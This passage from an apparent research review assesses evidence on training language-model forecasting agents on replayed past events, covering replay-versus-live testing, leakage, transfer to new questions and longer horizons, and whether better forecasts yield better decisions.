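A clean test would run each agent twice on the same questions. The agent would first forecast with the live web while the questions were open, and researchers would save the material for a replay. Later, the agent would forecast again in a replay of the same day. Because the questions and outcomes are identical, any consistent difference in scores must come from the replay itself, through missing pages, leaks or the agent noticing that it is in a replay. The researchers would then test the same agents live in later periods. If the first two runs had agreed but the agents' ranking now changed by more than expected by chance, the likely cause would be a change in events or in the mix of questions. Chai and colleagues' comparison can't separate the effects of replay from those changes, because its replayed and live questions came from different months.

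The test would also need many more agents. If the measured correlation between replay and live scores were 0.9, the test would need about 19 separately built agents to put the lower end of the 95% interval at 0.75. Some of the agents should have similar scores, and some should be the same agent before and after a single change, because developers mostly use replays to choose between such close alternatives. Researchers should publish the replay ranking before any live question resolves, so that they can't pick the most flattering comparison afterwards, and should calculate margins of error by resampling whole groups of related questions.

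Developers could do all this within a year for forecasts a month ahead. The test needs several live periods, and for forecasts a year ahead, each one takes at least a year. A developer wouldn't have to repeat that wait for every change to an agent, but until someone has completed the test once, there is no direct evidence that replay rankings hold for forecasts that far ahead.

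## Does judgment learned in replay carry over to new events and tasks?

Developers train an agent on past events so that it will do better on events it hasn't seen, and some also hope it will give better advice and make better plans. The evidence that this training carries over is good for later questions that resemble the training questions, but it gets much weaker as the new task becomes less similar.

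### Later questions of the same kind

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 resolved yes/no questions from Polymarket, plus 100,000 that a language model had written from news and similar material. For each question, the model read headlines from before the forecast date and gave a probability. It went through the questions in date order, and only once, because a second pass led it to memorize the outcomes. It was then tested on 1,265 Polymarket questions, all with forecast dates after the last training question had resolved.

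| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained model, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Combining seven forecasts helps by itself, but it probably doesn't explain most of the gain. A second model, trained with a different algorithm, scored 0.192, and the paper doesn't mention combining its forecasts.

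The researchers also turned the forecasts into simulated bets. For each question, a program bought one share on the side the model considered underpriced, at the market price plus one cent. Each share paid $1 if that side won. The trained model's bets cost $433 and made a profit of $52, or 12%, compared with a profit of $39 for o1. If the prices had been accurate and the bets independent, luck would typically have moved the total by about $14 in either direction, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the profit. Nearly all of it came from questions priced between 40% and 60%.

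Leakage may have contributed, though. The headlines came from Exa, whose date-filtered results revealed most of the outcomes in Tao and colleagues' later test. Turtel and colleagues removed questions that another model flagged for leaked news. But even the untrained model made money, with forecasts much less accurate than the market prices. That could happen if some headlines contained news that traders didn't have yet, or if prices in small markets were out of date. Both versions of the model read the same headlines, so the gain from training is more reliable than the profit, unless training taught the model to make better use of leaks.

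*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* used far more questions about far more subjects. Language models turned about 248,000 news articles into 52,183 questions with short free-form answers, such as who would become the next chief executive of Procter & Gamble. The researchers used these and 2,000 yes/no questions from Metaculus to train OpenForecaster-8B, a version of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. The training news ended in April 2025. The 302 test questions covered May to August and came from five news outlets that weren't in the training set. The forecaster could read only news published at least a month before each question resolved.

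Training improved accuracy and calibration, and the trained model's probability score was better than that of GPT-OSS-120B, which is 15 times its size. All the models tended to do worse on questions from later months, but the trained model stayed ahead of its original version throughout. Qwen's developers publish no cutoff date for its training data, so that data may have already covered the events in some of the training questions. This overlap can't explain the test results, because the test questions resolved after Qwen's release.

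The results depended heavily on the choice of training questions. When the researchers trained a model on 30,000 unfiltered questions from the generator, its forecasts got worse. More than 40% of the generated questions contained the answer, so the model could probably earn reward by finding it in the text, which doesn't work on properly written questions. Once the researchers removed these giveaways, training improved the forecasts. Training on 10,000 fully checked questions worked better than training on 30,000 with only the giveaways removed. *Curating the Future*, a later version of the paper, attributes the damage to shortcuts that the model learned from unfiltered questions.

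Forecasting skill can fail to carry over even to a different question format. The researchers trained copies of the Qwen model on different sets of 20,000 questions and tested them on 207 free-form questions, using a score where making no forecast earns 0 and higher is better. Free-form training raised the score from −0.009 to 0.086, while yes/no training raised it only to 0.004. Free-form training didn't improve yes/no forecasts on Metaculus. The yes/no questions came from Manifold and the free-form ones from *Forbes* articles, so differences in subject may be part of the reason.

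A trained agent can also beat much larger models and still be a poor forecaster. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to search for evidence and to forecast, using 2,113 Polymarket questions. On 265 later questions, its Brier score was 0.254, slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256. But always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, and the market scored 0.189. The questions were hard because the researchers kept only those with a market price between 10% and 90%.

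The training did improve calibration, and the agent learned to submit an answer almost every time, up from 79%. It also learned to search less, making 2.25 attempts per question instead of 3.8. In one published run, set on 11 June 2026, the agent forecast whether President Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The leak filter blocked two pages it tried to open, and it relied on evidence about 2018 and the 2024 election campaign. It gave a 20% chance, and there was no meeting. Stopping early makes sense when a filter withholds much of what an agent finds, but on the live web, another search might have turned up that week's news. The habit could therefore suit the replay better than the real task.

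### Questions from another source

Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* describes how Mantic, a forecasting company, trained gpt-oss-120b, the open model that OpenForecaster-8B outscored, on about 10,000 machine-written questions about whether an event would happen by a certain date. Other agents did the research beforehand and gave the model summaries. Mantic tested the model on 113 yes/no questions from Metaculus's bot tournament for the second quarter of 2025.

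On Metaculus's scale, always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Always answering 18.8%, the share of "yes" outcomes in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3. Training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's, the best score among the untrained models.

The dates are a problem because the model trained partly on events that came after those in the test. The test questions resolved between May and July 2025, but the training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025.

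The model could have learned about later events from the research summaries it saw in training. One test question was whether Haley Stevens would announce a run for the US Senate in Michigan before May 2025. If the training set included a question from autumn 2025 about the Michigan race, its summary would probably have named Stevens as a candidate. The rewards could also have taught the model general facts about 2025 that a forecaster working in April of that year couldn't have known, such as how often the US government carried out the measures it announced.

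Reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to teach facts, because each attempt gets only a single score and the model trains only on the words it wrote. Still, a model often repeats facts from a summary in its reasoning, and the test is small enough for a few facts to matter. If later knowledge raised the probability of the true outcome from 30% to 95% on five of the 113 questions, the average would rise by about 7.4 points under Metaculus's formula, slightly more than the whole gain.

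Mantic also trained a version without the summaries or its special forecasting tools, and that version gained only 3 points. This result doesn't show whether the model mainly memorised outcomes. If it did, we might expect the largest gain in the version with no research to use, but that version also had less opportunity to learn later news because it never read the summaries. To find out, Mantic could train only on questions that resolved before April 2025, or test the existing model on questions from 2026.

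The same doubt affects another result from this experiment. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for the best way to combine five forecasts from several models, and the best combination took two from the trained model. They attribute its value to its forecasts differing from the other models'. Every model in the comparison had a knowledge cutoff before the tournament, but only this one had then trained on later events, and some knowledge of those events would also make its forecasts differ.

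Tests that separate training and test dates more clearly suggest that some skill carries over to other question sources. AlphaBet, by Ye and colleagues, trained on Polymarket events up to February 2026 and improved on FutureX questions from the following three months. OpenForecaster-8B improved on 449 Metaculus questions from May to November 2025, although a few larger models did better.

### Live tools and live events

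Levy first trained models on resolved questions with the Wikipedia tool, and they ended up answering 50% to everything. A separate experiment suggests that noisy outcomes were a likely reason. The experiment used arithmetic word problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as the percentage chance of a "yes". When the training reward used the number itself, a small model got about 75% of the answers right. When the reward used a random yes or no drawn with that chance, the model got about 65% right after training on 512 examples, no better than one rewarded only for the correct format.

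In the thesis, Levy therefore used market prices, giving small Qwen models a summary of the news on each of the 512 most heavily traded Polymarket markets and rewarding them for matching the current price. The trained models scored between −0.31 and −0.42 on a measure of agreement with the market, where values closer to zero are better, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −0.62. This is evidence that the trained models learned to predict prices, which is a different task from predicting outcomes.

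In a note added in October 2026, Levy examines leakage in this experiment. Of 1,024 summaries, one contained the exact market price and seven contained a figure close to it. Levy calculates that the four of these summaries in the main experiment could have changed the gap between two models by at most 0.039, far less than the observed gap of 0.2 to 0.3. That calculation spreads the effect over all 512 markets. If the scores cover only the 128 test markets, the limit is about 0.16, still smaller than the gap. Claude also read the same summaries.

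In the note, Levy also regrets that the test wasn't separated in time from the training. The 128 test markets were simply the last of the 512, so they could share events with the training markets. Levy writes that separating them makes no difference in more recent work, but the thesis itself can't show whether the skill carried over to later events.

In more recent work, described in an essay under the name ivy0, Levy trained a much larger model, DeepSeek V3.1, on real outcomes with the date-masked tools. ivy0 tested it on 100 random questions from Metaculus's spring 2026 bot tournament, which opened after nearly all the training questions had resolved, and reports that it did far better than leading closed models. If scores varied as much as in FutureSearch's comparison of two agents, the margin of error for 100 questions would be about 0.013 on the Brier scale. The test can therefore detect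 a large gain, but not small differences between the many versions ivy0 tried on the same questions.

In March 2026, one version of the model entered Metaculus's live competitions and won a few hundred dollars. ivy0 presents this as evidence that what the model learned with masked tools also works with live ones. The evidence is weak because the untrained model didn't compete for comparison, and ivy0 acknowledges that the trained model didn't match the best systems. Versions limited to three tool calls per question in training also did well when tested with ten, and the lower limit made training much cheaper.

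ivy0 found that training on market prices quickly improved the model's performance on heavily traded markets but helped little on other kinds of questions. The suggested reason is that people write a great deal about popular markets, so the model learns to find other people's forecasts online instead of reasoning for itself, which doesn't work on questions nobody has discussed.

A model can also get better at live questions without any training on outcomes. Chai and colleagues trained their agent on grades of its reasoning instead. The untrained model scored 53.6 out of 100 on FutureX in September 2026, and a better harness and training on example runs raised this to 67.9. After further training on the grades, the score was 67.7 with one algorithm and 73.5 with another. To credit a live gain to outcome rewards, a developer would need to enter an otherwise identical agent, trained without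 those rewards, in the same live test.

### Other abilities

Some of what a model learns from forecasting carries over to questions that aren't about the future. OpenForecaster-8B was better calibrated than the original Qwen model on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, and on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, two difficult exams in science and other subjects. A developer could use the better calibration to reduce false statements, for example by having the model answer "I do not know" whenever its confidence is below 10%.

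A model can become better calibrated without knowing more or reasoning better. For example, a model that can't name the founder of a town can still learn to give its guess a 5% chance instead of 60%. If forecasting mainly teaches an overconfident model to lower its confidence, the model's calibration will improve on any hard test.

Forecasting skill can also be narrow. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested how well language models could forecast the rest of an AI training run from its first 20%. Skill at predicting loss curves, which track a model's errors, didn't carry over to reward curves, which track its success in reinforcement learning.

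There is very little evidence on whether judgment learned in replay carries over to advice, planning or decisions. The simulated bets in Turtel and colleagues' study come closest, but a fixed rule chose the side of each bet and always bought one share, so the model only made forecasts. ivy0 included personal questions such as "If I do X, will I regret it?" in the training of the last two versions, which did best on the Metaculus test. But other training questions changed at the same time, and the essay gives no results on personal decisions.

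### Longer horizons

Most of this training and testing looks only days to a few months ahead. Turtel and colleagues' examples include the highest temperature in London on a particular day. Afifi and colleagues set their forecast dates 7 to 90 days before the outcome. Half of AlphaBet's test forecasts were made within six days of the close. Sample questions in Mantic's test had deadlines at the end of April or June, within the quarter of the tournament.

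Only one result covers forecasts more than a year ahead, and it doesn't compare them with outcomes. The OpenForecaster project asked its model about events up to 2028 and checked whether the probabilities were consistent with each other. For example, the chance that two things both happen shouldn't be higher than the chance of either one. Training reduced the amount a bettor could gain from the contradictions by 15%, and a second, statistical measure of inconsistency by 4%. These figures come from the paper's detailed results and the developers' post *OpenForecaster*, while the paper's main text gives 44% and 19%. The model got worse on one check, as its probabilities for an event and its opposite were further from adding up to 100% than before training.

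A model can also be consistent without foresight. One that gives every event a 50% chance passes both of the checks just described. Consistent probabilities for 2028 are useful, but they don't show that the model's forecasts are more accurate.

Skill at forecasting a few weeks ahead may not extend to forecasting years ahead, because the two require different work. An agent can forecast whether a bill will pass next week by looking for a vote count and the party leaders' statements, but to forecast whether a similar law will exist in three years, it has to consider elections, court cases and proposals that nobody has made yet. An agent that earned its rewards by finding the latest vote count has had no practice at considering these.

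A developer could test this now with an older open model whose training data ends in, say, late 2022. The developer could train one copy on short-term questions that resolved by June 2023, then have both that copy and the original forecast from July 2023 what would happen by July 2026. The model would be weak by today's standards, but the comparison would show whether practice on short-term questions helps at all with three-year ones.

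### From better forecasts to better decisions

The argument that forecasting teaches general judgment starts from a standard account of choice. The value of an option a is

V(a) = Σ P(o | a) U(o).

The sum covers the possible outcomes o. P(o | a) is the chance of an outcome if someone takes option a, and U(o) is how good that outcome would be. ivy0 argues that a superhuman forecaster would supply the probabilities. ivy0 also suggests that forecasting could produce better advisers. Current training tends to reward answers that match expert opinion or immediately please the user. A model could instead learn to predict whether the user would later be glad to have followed its advice. ivy0 considers this relatively safe because the model would only answer questions, and people would take the actions.

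More accurate estimates should help somewhat with choosing between options, because smaller errors limit how much worse the chosen option can be than the best one. If every estimated chance of success is within 3 percentage points of the truth, the option with the highest estimate has a true chance of success at most 6 points below that of the best option.

A forecaster with better average accuracy can still make a worse choice. Suppose plan A has a 50% chance of success and plan B has 46%. One forecaster estimates 70% and 66%, which is far too optimistic, but picks the right plan. Another estimates 47% and 49%, which is much more accurate, but picks the wrong one. This choice depends only on the difference between the plans, while a Brier score measures each forecast separately.

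*When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans* (2026) found a similar gap in systems that plan from images by predicting what each plan would lead to. Training reduced the prediction error in all 18 set-ups, by up to 30%. It also improved choices on a task of pushing a block into position, removing 26% of the shortfall from choosing with perfect foresight for one model and 57% for another. On three other tasks it removed only 3% to 19%, and on a fifth there was no detectable improvement. These systems are very different from language-model forecasters, but the results show that better prediction can improve choices a lot or hardly at all.

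The formula also needs probabilities for options that nobody took, and a replay has no outcomes to correct those. For example, a model could learn from real cases that people who go to hospital are more likely to die within a month than people who stay at home. That would help it forecast deaths accurately, but it would be a bad reason to tell someone with chest pain to stay at home, because people go to hospital when they are already ill.

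Making a decision also requires thinking of options, and a reward for good probabilities may do little to encourage that. When the OpenForecaster researchers used only a Brier-type reward, their model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions. On a hard question, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns an average reward of only 0.01, so training barely favored finding one over answering "Unknown". Adding a separate reward for correct answers reduced the share of "Unknown" answers to about 4%. In a business decision, the equivalent would be judging the proposed plans accurately without ever suggesting a better one.

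Carrying out a decision takes skills beyond judgment. In KellyBench, several agents wrote code to calculate the right bet size but never used it, and more accurate probabilities wouldn't have fixed that.

Finally, a forecast can't supply U(o), the value that a person places on each outcome. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 90% of people like the user would be content in a secure job, and 60% after starting a company. An adviser rewarded for later contentment would recommend the job. But the user may care more about building something new than about being content, and we can't determine which should matter more from records of what happened to other people.
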